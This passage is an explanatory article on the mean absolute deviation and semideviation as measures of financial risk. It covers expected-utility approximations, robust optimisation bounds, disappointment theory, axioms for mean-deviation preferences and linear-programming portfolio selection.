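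The approximation did worse when returns were more spread out, as they are for single shares over a year, but holding five or six shares largely removed this problem. The approximation also did worse for extremely cautious investors. Levy and Markowitz dismissed the utility function describing such investors as pathological, because someone who had it would prefer a sure 10% return to an even chance of no return or a gain of any size they chose.

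A high correlation does not prove that the approximation leads to good choices. Funds with higher mean returns tend to have both higher expected utility and higher approximate scores, so some of the correlation would appear even if the approximation handled risk badly. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed measuring how much certainty equivalent an investor loses by using the approximation to choose a portfolio.

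Kritzman describes such a test, which he ran with Jan-Hein Cremers and Sébastien Page in 2003. They compared portfolios of American and foreign stocks, bonds, private equity and real estate. Three of these asset classes had clearly non-normal returns. On a $100 million portfolio, the approximation cost an investor with logarithmic utility $50 a month, a more cautious investor $19 and a bolder one $222. Even the largest of these costs was less than a hundredth of a percentage point a year. *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* likewise found that the approximate and exact portfolios were often virtually identical.

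This is stronger evidence than the correlations, but it concerns ordinary portfolios. Markowitz acknowledges a 1986 study by Robert Grauer in which the approximation could do poorly for highly leveraged portfolios. Refining the formula further has little value for most investors because, according to the textbook chapter *Utility based portfolios*, errors in the estimated means and covariances are ten times as large as the potential gain.

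### Markowitz's test of the MAD and other measures

In the same 2012 article, Markowitz complained that advocates of other risk measures never tested them in this way. He wanted the advocates either to explain why they rejected expected utility or to show that their measures approximated it better than variance does.

Markowitz (2012), in *Which risk-measure best represents return distributions with large deviations?*, then compared variance, semivariance, the MAD, value at risk (the loss that a position exceeds only with some small probability) and conditional value at risk (a lower-tail average). He used expected logarithmic utility as the benchmark, and some of the historical return series included losses of 70%, 80% and 90%. Such losses are a severe test because logarithmic utility falls without limit as a loss approaches 100%.

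In *Risk-Return Analysis*, Markowitz and Kenneth Blay repeat the comparison with a century of data. According to the *Financial Analysts Journal*'s 2017 review of the book, none of the alternatives improved on variance, though Markowitz cautioned that other formulas based on the same measures might do better than the ones he tried.

Two returns with a mean of zero and a MAD of 20% show why the MAD is at a disadvantage here.

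| Return | Exact expected log | Variance approximation |
|---|---|---|
| ±20%, even chances | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| ±90%, probability 1/9 each, otherwise 0 | −0.185 | −0.090 |

Any formula that uses only the mean and the MAD gives both returns the same score. The variance formula captures only half the loss in expected utility from the second return, but it ranks the two correctly.

The choice of benchmark also favours variance, because logarithmic utility is smooth and variance is the measure of spread that appears in the expansion of a smooth function. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about people whose attitude to gains and losses changes abruptly at some reference point. It also does not show that variance is the only adequate measure. Estrada found in *Mean-Semivariance Behavior* that a criterion based on the mean and semivariance was almost perfectly correlated with expected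 utility.

### The worst case for a known mean and MAD

The MAD is connected to expected utility in a different way, which needs no approximation. Suppose a decision maker knows only that a payoff lies between a and b and has mean μ and MAD d. *More bounds on the expectation of a convex function* (Ben-Tal and Hochman, 1972) gives the exact limits on an expected value under these conditions. For every concave utility function, the same three-point distribution gives the lowest expected utility. The earlier ±1,000 gamble is an example of this distribution.

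To see why, draw one straight line from the utility at a to the utility at μ, and another from there to the utility at b. A concave curve never lies below a line joining two of its points, so u is at least as high as this bent line everywhere between a and b. Let s₁ be the slope of the first line and s₂ the slope of the second. The height of the bent line at x is

u(μ) − s₁ max(μ − x, 0) + s₂ max(x − μ, 0).

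The average shortfall below the mean and the average excess above it are both d/2, so taking averages gives

E[u(X)] ≥ u(μ) − (d/2)(s₁ − s₂).

The right-hand side is the same for every distribution with this mean and MAD. A payoff reaches the bound if it takes only the values a, μ and b, where the curve and the bent line meet. The average shortfall then comes entirely from a, so the probability of a times (μ − a) must equal d/2. The same reasoning for b gives

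P(a) = d/(2(μ − a)), P(b) = d/(2(b − μ)),

and μ takes the remaining probability.

For a payoff between 0 and 100 with a mean of 60 and a MAD of 20, the probabilities are 20/120 = 1/6 at 0, 20/80 = 1/4 at 100, and 7/12 at 60. With square-root utility, the expected utility is

(1/6) × 0 + (7/12) × 7.746 + (1/4) × 10 = 7.02,

and the certainty equivalent is 7.02², or about 49.3. Any other payoff that fits the description is worth at least that much to this person.

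A payoff with just one value on each side of the mean gives the highest expected utility. For square-root utility, the best such payoff is about 84 with probability 0.42 and about 43 otherwise.

| What the decision maker knows | Lowest certainty equivalent | Highest certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Interval and mean | 36 | 60 |
| Interval, mean and MAD | 49.3 | 58.3 |

Learning the MAD therefore narrows the range from 24 to 9.

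The bound is a kind of penalised score, with u(μ) in place of the mean and a penalty proportional to the MAD. Among payoffs with the same interval and mean, someone who judges each by its worst-case expected utility ranks them by the MAD, whatever their concave utility function. This is a good reason to use the MAD when little else is known, but not when the full probabilities are available, because judging by the worst case would ignore some of that information.

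The bound can also be too low to be useful. With logarithmic utility, an outcome of zero has a utility of minus infinity, so the 1/6 chance of zero in the worst case makes expected utility minus infinity. The ceiling matters less in this example, since raising it from 100 to 1,000 lowers the worst certainty equivalent under square-root utility from 49.3 to 45.0.

### If the decision maker knows the variance instead

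When the variance is known, the worst distribution depends on the utility function. The table uses the same interval and mean, with a variance of 400. With the utility function min(x, 75), money beyond 75 adds no utility.

| Utility function | Worst distribution with variance 400 | Worst distribution with MAD 20 |
|---|---|---|
| √x | 0 (10%) or 66.7 (90%) | 0, 60 or 100 |
| min(x, 75) | 50 (80%) or 100 (20%) | 0, 60 or 100 |
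| min(x, 60) | 40 (50%) or 80 (50%) | 0, 60 or 100 |

The mean and variance determine the average of any parabola, so a parabola that lies below the utility function and touches it gives a lower bound on expected utility. The points where they touch depend on how the utility function curves. With the MAD, a bent line replaces the parabola, and it meets every concave utility function at the same three points.

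This advantage of the MAD depends on the utility function being concave, which it is not for someone who cares only about the chance of ending at or below some threshold. In the example, the chance of a payoff of 30 or less is at most 1/3, reached when the outcomes are 30, 60 and 100. For a payoff of 20 or less, the maximum is 1/4, reached when the lowest outcome is 20 instead of 30. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) derives the worst cases for such thresholds.

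The advantage also depends on knowing the interval. Kleer, van Leeuwaarden and Verseveldt (2024), in *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand*, point out that when outcomes are unbounded, a known MAD allows heavier tails than a known variance, including tails with infinite variance. If losses are unbounded, the worst expected utility can be minus infinity even when the MAD is modest.

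### Robust decisions with three scenarios

A planner who doesn't know the probabilities can use distributionally robust optimisation, which means judging each action by its expected profit under the worst distribution that fits the known facts, then choosing the action with the highest result. Normally, each action could have a different worst distribution, so the planner must search over distributions and actions together. But if profit is a concave function of the uncertain quantity for every action, and the planner knows that quantity's interval, mean and MAD, the worst distribution is the same for every action, and the planner needs to consider only three scenarios. Postek, Ben-Tal and colleagues (2018), in *Robust optimization with ambiguous stochastic constraints under mean and dispersion information*, replaced the usual variance with the MAD to use this result.

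*A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty* (Papavassilopoulos, Hanasusanto and Wang, 2025) applies it to manufacturers, such as fashion firms, that buy raw material and make some goods before they know demand. Once they learn demand, they can turn leftover material into more goods at a higher cost. The paper proves that profit is concave in demand, so the three-point distribution applies, and the best plan is one of only six combinations of material and initial production.

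Suppose demand lies between 0 and 100 units, with a mean of 60 and a MAD of 20. Each unit sells for $50 and needs $5 of material. Making it costs $10 in advance or $15 later. The firm can decide each part of the plan by comparing costs and gains per unit.

- Making the first 60 units in advance saves $5 each if demand is 60 or 100, which has probability 5/6, and wastes $10 each if demand is zero, which has probability 1/6. The expected saving of $4.17 exceeds the expected waste of $1.67, so the firm makes them.
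- Making another 40 in advance saves $5 each with probability 1/4 and wastes $10 each with probability 3/4, so the firm waits.
- Buying material for those 40 costs $5 each and earns $35 each, before the cost of material, with probability 1/4. The expected gain of $8.75 exceeds the cost, so the firm buys it.

The firm therefore buys material for 100 units and makes 60 of them in advance. Its expected profit is at least $1,750 for any demand distribution that fits the three facts.

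This guarantee requires the firm to know the mean, MAD and limits of demand, which are hard to know for a new product. Papavassilopoulos and colleagues build a second model for firms that have only a sample of past demand. This data-driven model considers all distributions close to the sample, and is the one they credit with superior robustness in their simulations.

The number of scenarios also grows quickly with the number of uncertain quantities. If the quantities are independent, the worst case combines three values of each, as the formula in *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) shows. Ten quantities give 59,049 scenarios, and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

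## Preferences that subtract a deviation from the mean

A penalised mean can approximate expected utility, but a person could also rank payoffs directly by their mean minus λ times their semideviation. Such preferences violate the independence axiom, the central assumption of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, a person who prefers X to Y also prefers getting X with some probability and Z otherwise to getting Y with the same probability and Z otherwise.

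The table scores four options at λ = 0.5.

| Option | Mean | Semideviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,200 | 640 | 2,880 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 750 | 562.5 | 468.75 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 800 | 640 | 480 |

The person prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. A 20% chance of 4,000 is the same as a 25% chance of receiving the 80% gamble, so the independence axiom requires the same preference in both pairs.

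Dividing the chances by four reduces the larger prize's advantage in mean from 200 to 50. Its disadvantage in semideviation shrinks much more, from 640 to 77.5, because the smaller prize is no longer certain.

Any weight on the semideviation between about 0.31 and 0.65 produces this reversal. The range for the standard deviation is only 0.125 to 0.166, and no weight on the variance produces it. With a weight of 0.00007 on the variance, the person makes the opposite reversal. She prefers the 80% chance of 4,000 (worth 3,021 to her) to the sure 3,000, but prefers the 25% chance of 3,000 (worth 632) to the 20% chance of 4,000 (worth 621).

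### The common-ratio effect and the money pump

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais described reversals like the one in the table, and economists call this version the common-ratio effect. He thought expected utility theory was wrong to leave out the dispersion of psychological values. In an experiment published in 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered 95 people the same choices. They found that 80% of the people took the sure 3,000 over the 80% chance of 4,000, and 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000 over the 25% chance of 3,000.

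The semideviation penalty therefore describes behaviour correctly in a case where expected utility does not. But this is weak evidence for the semideviation in particular, since economists have proposed many other theories of such choices. *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (Starmer, 2000) surveys them.

Critics who want a theory to give good advice see the reversal as a fault. Etchart (2002) explains that violating independence apparently makes people inconsistent over time, which may lead them to choose dominated options, avoid free information or accept a series of trades that each look attractive but together lose money (a money pump).

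Suppose the person holds a ticket with a 25% chance of reaching a final stage that pays 3,000. For a fee of 10, a dealer offers to replace the final prize with an 80% chance of 4,000. She accepts, because her score rises from 468.75 to 470 after the fee. If she reaches the final stage, the dealer offers to change the prize back to a sure 3,000 for another 100. The sure prize scores 120 more than the gamble, so she accepts again. She has then paid 110 to get back the prize she started with. If she never reaches the final stage, she has still paid the first fee of 10.

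If she foresees her change of mind, she would rather settle the choice before learning whether she reaches the final stage. She would pay up to 11.25, the difference between 480 and 468.75, to avoid learning this before she chooses.

Loomes and Sugden (1986), in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, nevertheless defend such violations as rational and dynamically consistent. They argue that people form an expectation about a gamble and then feel disappointment or elation relative to it. In the example, the person's mean payoff was 800 when she chose the gamble. If she still measures shortfalls from 800 at the final stage, the gamble scores 3,200 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 800 = 3,120. The sure 3,000 has no shortfall and scores 3,000, so she keeps the gamble and the dealer earns nothing more. The money pump works only if her reference point moves to the new mean when she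 gets good news.

### Disappointment and elation

In *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Bell (1985) begins by observing that $10,000 may please a person much more as the top prize in a lottery than as the lowest. He argues that decision makers may pay a premium to avoid disappointment, and he offers his model both to describe how people decide and to advise them.

Chauveau and Nalpas (2010), in *Disappointment Models*, write Loomes and Sugden's version as a formula. If each extra dollar is worth the same to the person, apart from disappointment and elation, the score is

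V(X) = μ + E[f(X − μ)],

where f is an increasing function with f(0) = 0. It gives the pleasure of landing above the mean or the pain of landing below it.

The semideviation penalty follows if both feelings are proportional to the distance from the mean. Let each dollar of shortfall cost a and each dollar of excess add b. The average shortfall and the average excess both equal the semideviation L, so

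V(X) = μ + bL − aL = μ − (a − b)L.

The penalty weight λ is therefore a − b, the amount by which disappointment is stronger than elation. A person who feels both equally strongly is indifferent to risk, however intense the feelings are.

For the earlier payoff of 100, 60 or −40, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, let a = 0.8 and b = 0.3. The mean is 60, so the outcomes feel like 112, 60 and −120. Their average is 50, which equals the mean minus half the semideviation. The same values of a and b fit Bell's observation. With even chances, a prize of $10,000 feels like $11,500 if the alternative was nothing, and like $6,000 if it was $20,000.

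A variance penalty requires f(d) = kd − cd², where c is the weight on the variance and k can be any constant, because deviations from the mean average zero. This function peaks at d = k/(2c), so beyond that point a larger windfall feels worse than a smaller one. Disappointment theory therefore fits the absolute measures more naturally than the variance, at least when windfalls have no upper limit.

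The semideviation criterion can violate independence only when payoffs have different means. Among payoffs with the same mean z, it is ordinary expected utility with the utility function x − λ max(z − x, 0), so independence holds. Chauveau and Nalpas base their axioms on this fact, requiring independence only among payoffs with the same mean.

### Is the mean the right reference point?

An example from Kahneman and Tversky, retold in *Decision affect theory* (1997), suggests that people also compare outcomes with things other than the mean. The winning number in a lottery is 865304. John holds 361204, Mary holds 965304 and Peter holds 865305. Most people agree that Peter is the most upset. All three tickets presumably had the same chance of winning and therefore the same mean, so disappointment measured from the mean would be equal. But the example concerns feelings after the draw and does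 not show that people anticipate near misses when they choose a ticket.

Other disappointment theories use different reference points. In Faruk Gul's 1991 theory, people compare the outcome with the gamble's certainty equivalent. *Mean-Risk Analysis with Enhanced Behavioral Content* (Cillo and Delquié, 2013) derives a mean–risk criterion from disappointment measured against several reference points.

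Suppose a person compares the outcome with every outcome that could have occurred, weighting each by its probability. If disappointment and elation are again proportional to distance, L in the formula becomes half the average distance between two independent draws of the payoff. The new L distinguishes the ±20 coin flip from the gamble that pays ±1,000 with probability 0.01 each. Both have a semideviation of 10, but L is 10 for the coin flip and 19.8 for the rare gamble. The tie therefore comes from using the mean as the only reference point, which a theory of disappointment does not require.

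### Penalising the spread of utility

In *Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance*, Pavlo Blavatskyy proposes a criterion that keeps a utility function but subtracts a semideviation:

E[u(X)] − ρ × (semideviation of u(X)), with ρ between −1 and 1.

With ρ = 0 this is expected utility, and with u(x) = x it is the mean minus ρ times the ordinary semideviation. A negative ρ describes someone who likes dispersion.

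Blavatskyy replaces the variance mainly because penalising it can lead to choosing a dominated gamble. Positive values of ρ up to 1 prevent this for the same reason that a semideviation penalty does up to λ = 1. Negative values down to −1 also prevent it. At ρ = −1, the score is the average after raising every utility below the mean to the mean, and this average cannot fall when an outcome improves. For ρ between −1 and 0, the score is a weighted average of that score and expected utility.

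His model also accommodates the Allais paradox and an example from Paul Samuelson, whose colleague refused a coin flip to win $200 or lose $100 but said he would accept a hundred of them. With u(x) = x and ρ = 0.8, one flip scores 50 − 0.8 × 75 = −10. A hundred independent flips have a mean of $5,000 and a semideviation of about $597, so they score about 4,520. A decision maker with these preferences would therefore refuse one flip but accept a hundred, as Samuelson's colleague did.

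A curved utility function adds a second source of caution. Consider a coin flip between 0 and 100 with u(x) = √x and ρ = 0.4. The average utility is 5 and its semideviation is 2.5, so the score is 5 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 4, which is the utility of a sure 16. Under expected utility alone, the flip would be worth a sure 25, which is 25 less than its mean of 50. The curvature of u accounts for 25 of the 34 that the person gives up to avoid risk, and disappointment accounts for the other 9. Chauveau and Nalpas divide the risk premium into the same two parts.

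Unlike the mean minus a semideviation, this criterion allows caution to depend on wealth, because the same loss reduces utility less where u is flatter. But an analyst has to estimate a whole utility function as well as ρ.

### Axioms for mean and deviation

Disappointment theory starts from feelings. A different justification starts from conditions on choices and proves that anyone who meets them must use a mean and a deviation measure. Han and colleagues use seven axioms. Restated for gains, they are:

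- Monotonicity: a payoff that is at least as high in every state is at least as good.
- Added cash: adding the same sure amount to two payoffs does not change their ranking.
- Scaling at equal means: multiplying two payoffs with the same mean by the same positive number does not change their ranking.
- Risk aversion: spreading out a payoff without changing its mean never improves it, and a person strictly prefers the mean for certain to any uncertain payoff.
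- Sure equivalents: for every payoff, some sure amount is equally good.
- Blending at equal means: if two payoffs have the same mean and are equally good, holding a share of each is at least as good as holding either one.
- Continuity: if every payoff in a converging sequence is at least as good as Y, so is its limit, and likewise for payoffs no better than Y.

The axioms do not include independence, which concerns someone who receives one of two whole payoffs by chance. The blending axiom may look similar, but it concerns someone who holds half of each payoff and receives both halves.

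Bogdan Grechuk, Anton Molyboha and Michael Zabarankin published a similar set of axioms in 2012. Their version of the added-cash axiom applies only to payoffs with equal means. With this weaker axiom, the score can be any suitable function of the mean and a deviation measure, so how much mean a person gives up to avoid a given deviation can depend on the mean itself. Han and colleagues' stronger axiom rules this out and gives a much simpler formula.

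### Replacing the fixed weight with a function

Han and colleagues prove that a criterion based on the mean and a deviation measure D is monotone and shifts one for one with added cash exactly when it has the form

V(X) = μ − g(D),

where g(0) = 0, g never decreases, and g has a limited slope. The limit is 1 if D is scaled so that its largest possible ratio to the distance between the mean and the worst outcome is 1. The semideviation already has this scale, and the MAD needs halving. Every such criterion also respects second-order dominance.

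The added-cash property determines the form of the score, because subtracting the mean from a payoff must lower its score by exactly the mean. The remaining score depends only on D. The slope limit guarantees monotonicity. An improvement that raises the mean by m can raise D by at most m, so g(D) also rises by at most m and the score does not fall.

With the standard deviation, no choice of g makes the criterion both monotone and averse to risk. Suppose one option is a sure 50 and another pays 50 plus a one-in-a-million chance of an extra 1,000,000. The second is never worse than the first, so a monotone criterion must rank it at least as high. Its mean is 51 and its standard deviation is about 1,000. A coin flip between 1,050 and −948 has the same mean and a slightly smaller standard deviation, so the criterion must also rank the coin flip at least as high as the sure 50.

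The same construction works however small the difference in means and however large the standard deviation. A monotone criterion that uses only the mean and standard deviation must therefore ignore risk. The same holds if the criterion uses the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. An analyst can avoid this result only by restricting which payoffs are possible, as the earlier limits on windfalls do.

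With the semideviation as D, the shape of g determines how caution changes with the stakes. The table compares three penalties on a coin flip:

- linear, g(D) = D/2
- convex, g(D) = D − 100(1 − exp(−D/100))
- concave, g(D) = 100(1 − exp(−D/100)).

| Coin flip | Linear | Convex | Concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| +14 or −6 | 1.5 | 3.9 | −0.9 |
| +140 or −60 | 15 | 29.3 | 0.7 |
| +1,400 or −600 | 150 | −0.7 | 300.7 |
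| +14,000 or −6,000 | 1,500 | −900 | 3,900 |

A linear g applies the ordinary fixed weight to the deviation, and only a linear g gives a coherent risk measure. A convex g gives a convex risk measure. It subtracts at least as much for each extra unit of deviation as for the one before, so the person here accepts small coin flips and refuses large ones.

With a concave g, the penalty levels off, and the person refuses the smallest flip but accepts the others. This criterion still respects second-order dominance, but it can discourage people from reducing their exposure. For example, halving the stake of the +1,400 or −600 flip lowers its score from 301 to 108, less than half. The rule would be strange for an investor, though it might describe someone who dislikes any uncertainty but hardly distinguishes large risks from very large ones.

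Han and colleagues tested convex penalties on portfolios of 40 stocks from 2016 to 2023, using the distance from the mean to a lower-tail average as D. The one that penalised small deviations least gave an annual return of 9.3% with a volatility of 19.9%. The one closest to linear gave a return of 8.7% with a volatility of 12.1%. Han and colleagues warn against generalising from one data set.

*Optimal insurance with mean-deviation measures* (Boonen and Han, 2023) shows that a person with a convex penalty on deviation should choose a policy with a deductible, which covers all losses beyond a fixed amount, when the premium is a fixed multiple of the expected claim. The proof covers the standard deviation and a class of measures that includes the Gini coefficient, which is based on the average distance between two draws. The result also holds for the semideviation at safe weights, because among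 policies with the same expected claim, and so the same premium, one with a deductible leaves the policyholder with the least risk in the sense of second-order dominance.

### What people perceive as risk

These theories all assume that people dislike some kind of spread around the mean. Direct evidence on what people regard as risky only partly supports this assumption. The survey experiment *What Drives Risk Perception?* showed finance professionals and laypeople nine histograms of annual returns. All had a mean of 6%, but they differed in standard deviation (16% or 32%), skewness (−1, 0 or +1) and kurtosis (3 or 10.8). Participants rated from 1 to 7 how risky each investment seemed and how likely they would be to invest in it.

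The table gives the average change in these ratings, starting from a symmetric distribution with a standard deviation of 16% and a kurtosis of 3.

| Change in the distribution | Perceived risk, professionals | Perceived risk, laypeople | Willingness to invest, professionals | Willingness to invest, laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation doubles | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.35 | −0.26 |
| Skewness rises to +1 | +0.42 | +0.35 | −0.40 | −0.34 |
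| Skewness falls to −1 | −0.26 | −0.23 | +0.42 | +0.36 |

The effects of standard deviation on perceived risk were too small to distinguish from zero. Positive skewness, which means a longer tail of gains, made investments seem riskier, perhaps because a few large gains tend to come with more frequent small losses when the mean and standard deviation stay the same.

The researchers therefore compared nine other risk measures, including the absolute deviation, the semivariance and the probability of a loss. The probability of a loss was the best predictor, explaining 85% of the variation in professionals' average risk ratings across the distributions and 98% in their average willingness to invest. For laypeople the figures were 79% and 97%. These percentages come from only nine averages per group, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

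The results count against the MAD as a description of perceived risk as much as against the variance. Doubling the standard deviation without changing the shape of a distribution also doubles its MAD, yet the risk ratings hardly changed. The semivariance does worse, because at a fixed variance it tends to be lower for positively skewed returns, which participants considered riskier. Participants seem to have judged outcomes against zero rather than the mean. With a mean of 6%, a return of 3% is a disappointment in disappointment theory, but it is not a loss.

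Willingness to invest is closer to what a decision criterion should predict, and it did fall when the standard deviation doubled. This fits a penalty on spread, but it can't show whether people respond to the standard deviation or the MAD, since both doubled. The answers were also hypothetical, as participants' pay did not depend on them.

The probability of a loss would be a poor basis for advice, however well it predicts people's answers. It is 50% for the ±20 coin flip and 1% for the ±1,000 gamble, so by that measure the coin flip is far riskier, even for someone who would be ruined by a loss of 1,000.

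## Choosing a portfolio by linear programming

An investor who divides a sum of money among n shares chooses the fractions x₁, …, xₙ. They must add up to 1 and, if she cannot sell short, none can be negative. Markowitz's model finds the fractions with the lowest variance among portfolios whose mean return is at least a required level m:

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

subject to Σⱼ μⱼxⱼ ≥ m, Σⱼ xⱼ = 1 and xⱼ ≥ 0.

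Here μⱼ is the mean return of share j, and σᵢⱼ is the covariance of the returns of shares i and j, the average product of their deviations from their means. This is a quadratic program because the objective multiplies unknowns together. For n shares, it uses n(n + 1)/2 different covariances, or 500,500 for 1,000 shares.

Michalowski and Ogryczak (1998), in *Extending the MAD Portfolio Optimization Model to Incorporate Downside Risk Aversion*, list the reasons Konno and Yamazaki gave for the mean-variance model's limited popularity with investors: large quadratic programs were hard to solve, investors were reluctant to accept variance as a measure of risk, and the solution could contain too many small holdings to be practical. Konno and Yamazaki's *Mean-Absolute Deviation Portfolio Optimization Model and Its Applications to Tokyo Stock Market* replaced the variance with the MAD, which turns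 the problem into a linear program, where the objective and constraints involve only sums of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers.

### The linear program

Let rⱼₜ be the return of share j in period t. The investor treats the T past periods as equally likely scenarios for the future, so μⱼ is the average of share j's T returns. She wants to maximise the mean minus λ times the semideviation, with λ in the safe range from 0 to 1. The shortfall max(μ − X, 0) is not linear, but one extra variable dₜ per period gets around this:

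maximise Σⱼ μⱼxⱼ − (λ/T) Σₜ dₜ

subject to

- Σⱼ xⱼ = 1 and xⱼ ≥ 0, so that she invests all the money and sells nothing short
- dₜ ≥ Σⱼ (μⱼ − rⱼₜ)xⱼ for each period t, so that dₜ is at least the amount by which the portfolio falls below its mean in that period
- dₜ ≥ 0 for each period t, so that a return above the mean counts as no shortfall and cannot offset shortfalls in other periods.

A larger dₜ lowers the objective, so the solver reduces each dₜ to the higher of its two lower limits. That limit is the shortfall, so dₜ equals the shortfall even though no constraint requires it.

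This works only because the objective penalises deviations. If it rewarded them, the solver would raise dₜ without limit. In *A new behavioral model for portfolio selection using the Half-Full/Half-Empty approach*, Cesarone, Corradini and colleagues (2023) allow optimistic investors to reward deviations. Their model needs extra variables restricted to whole numbers, which make a program much harder to solve.

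### Why half the deviation constraints are enough

To represent the MAD directly, dₜ must be at least as large as the deviation in either direction. That takes two constraints per period:

dₜ ≥ Σⱼ (μⱼ − rⱼₜ)xⱼ and dₜ ≥ Σⱼ (rⱼₜ − μⱼ)xⱼ.

Minimising the semideviation requires only the constraint on the left, plus the requirement that dₜ is not negative, which solvers treat as a simple bound on a variable. Dropping the other T constraints doesn't change which portfolios are optimal, because the MAD is always twice the semideviation.

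The shortcut works only if the deviations are measured from the average of the same T returns. An investor with her own forecasts can use them for the mean in the objective, but if she also uses them in the deviation constraints, the excesses and shortfalls no longer balance, and the program does not minimise the MAD.

*Twenty years of linear programming based portfolio optimization* (Mansini, Ogryczak and Speranza, 2014) gives another version with two variables per period, one for the excess and one for the shortfall. One equation per period sets their difference equal to the portfolio's deviation.

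### An example with two assets

Suppose asset A returned 10%, 0% and −4% in three periods, and asset B returned −2%, 4% and 4%. Both have a mean of 2%, so every mixture does too, and the best portfolio is simply the one with the least spread. The program is to minimise (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)/3 subject to

- x_A + x_B = 1
- d₁ ≥ −8x_A + 4x_B
- d₂ ≥ 2x_A − 2x_B
- d₃ ≥ 6x_A − 2x_B

with no variable negative.

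If x is the share of A, the portfolio's deviations from its mean in the three periods are 12x − 4, 2 − 4x and 2 − 8x.

| Share of A | Deviation, period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | MAD | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2 | 2 | 2.667 | 8 |
| 1/4 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 9/28 | −0.143 | 0.714 | −0.571 | 0.476 | 0.286 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.667 | −0.667 | 0.444 | 0.296 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1.333 | 2.667 |

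The MAD is lowest at a share of 1/3. Just below 1/3, the portfolio falls short of its mean in periods 1 and 3, by a total of (4 − 12x) + (8x − 2) = 2 − 4x, which decreases as x rises. Just above 1/3, it falls short only in period 3, by 8x − 2, which increases as x rises. The two lines meet in a corner at the minimum, where the deviation in period 1 is zero.

The variance has no corners. Its derivative with respect to x is (448x − 144)/3, which is zero at x = 9/28, or about 32.1%. None of the three deviations is zero there.

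The corners also affect how the investor responds when one asset's mean return rises. Suppose every return on A rises by the same amount, so its deviations from the mean don't change. With a weight of 0.5 on the semideviation, she keeps 1/3 in A until its mean is 1.33 percentage points above B's. Then she moves to 1/2, and once the gap passes 2 points she puts everything in A. With a variance penalty, the share of A would rise steadily from 9/28 as the gap widened. A realistic problem has many more corners, so the jumps are usually smaller.

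### How many shares the solution holds

A linear program that has a solution always has one at a corner of the set of allowed choices. At a corner, the number of variables above zero is at most the number of constraints, not counting the simple bounds. This limits how many different shares the portfolio can contain.

Konno and Yamazaki put the limit on the number of shares held at 2T + 2, assuming no cap on the investment in any one share. In *A Reformulation of a Mean-Absolute Deviation Portfolio Optimization Model*, Feinstein and Thapa (1993) gave an equivalent program that lowers the limit to T + 2. They count one constraint for each of the T periods, one for the budget and one for the required mean. With 60 months of data, the portfolio holds at most 62 shares, however many are on offer, compared with 122 under the earlier limit. The penalised form above has no required mean, so its limit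 is T + 1.

The same kind of counting explains the exact zero in the example. Determining the fractions of k shares takes k equations. The budget constraint is one, and each period in which the portfolio's return exactly equals its mean gives another. A corner solution with 20 shares must therefore have returned exactly its mean in at least 19 of the past periods. There is no reason to expect this to continue, since the fractions were calculated to make it happen in those periods.

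A short list of holdings is cheaper to buy and manage, which gives Konno and Yamazaki's model an advantage on their third complaint about Markowitz's. But the limit on the number of holdings depends on the length of the data, not on how much diversification an investor needs.

### The Tokyo results

Konno and Yamazaki tested the linear program on historical returns of the stocks in the NIKKEI 225, an index of large Japanese companies. It produced a portfolio "quite similar" to Markowitz's in a fraction of the computing time.

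The similarity is unsurprising, because the two models give the same portfolios when returns are jointly normal. If the portfolios are nearly the same, the linear program finds roughly Markowitz's answer with little computation, but the test is not evidence that the MAD measures risk better.

Ararat and colleagues later reached a similar result. They formed minimum-MAD and minimum-variance portfolios from two years of daily returns, held them for 20 days, and repeated this across five collections of stocks, bonds, commodities and country funds. The annual volatilities of the two strategies differed by at most 0.15 percentage points in any collection. The weights can differ more than the risk does. In an illustration with two commodity indices and three Italian bond indices, the minimum-variance portfolio put 71% of the money into one asset, and the minimum-MAD portfolio put 94% into the same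 asset.

Konno and Yamazaki's model also does not require estimating a covariance matrix, although *Estimation Risk in Portfolio Selection* argues that skipping this step does more harm than good. Minimising variance does not require the matrix either. An analyst can define yₜ as the portfolio's deviation in period t and minimise the average of the yₜ², using the same returns as the linear program.

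### What remains of the speed advantage

For ordinary portfolios, little of linear programming's computational advantage remains. Mansini and colleagues describe current methods for quadratic programs as "quite competitive" with those for linear ones. In *Automatic Generation of Explicit Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2025), a standard tool solves a Markowitz problem with seven stocks in about half a millisecond. *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy* (2024) reports an average solve time of 0.07 seconds for 500 assets.

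That speed comes partly from a factor model, in which k common factors, such as the market as a whole, account for how n assets move together. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to nk² instead of n³. With 500 assets and 20 factors, nk² is 200,000 and n³ is 125 million.

The linear program can be at a disadvantage when there are many scenarios, because it needs a constraint for each one. With 10,000 simulated returns, it has 10,000 of these constraints. A quadratic program based on a covariance matrix stays the same size, because the analyst averages over the scenarios before solving it. Mansini and colleagues discuss ways to solve very large linear portfolio problems through an equivalent program called the dual. The algorithm also matters. In *An active-set method for sparse approximations. Part II* (2023), two solvers clearly outperformed a third, OSQP, on portfolio problems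 that included minimising the semideviation.

Linearity helps more when the investor faces practical restrictions, such as buying shares in lots of 100, paying a fixed fee per trade or holding shares in at most ten companies. Each restriction requires whole-number variables, and a solver may have to solve a long series of ordinary programs to find the best combination. Mansini and colleagues consider linear models more competitive here because the quadratic versions lack satisfactory solution methods.

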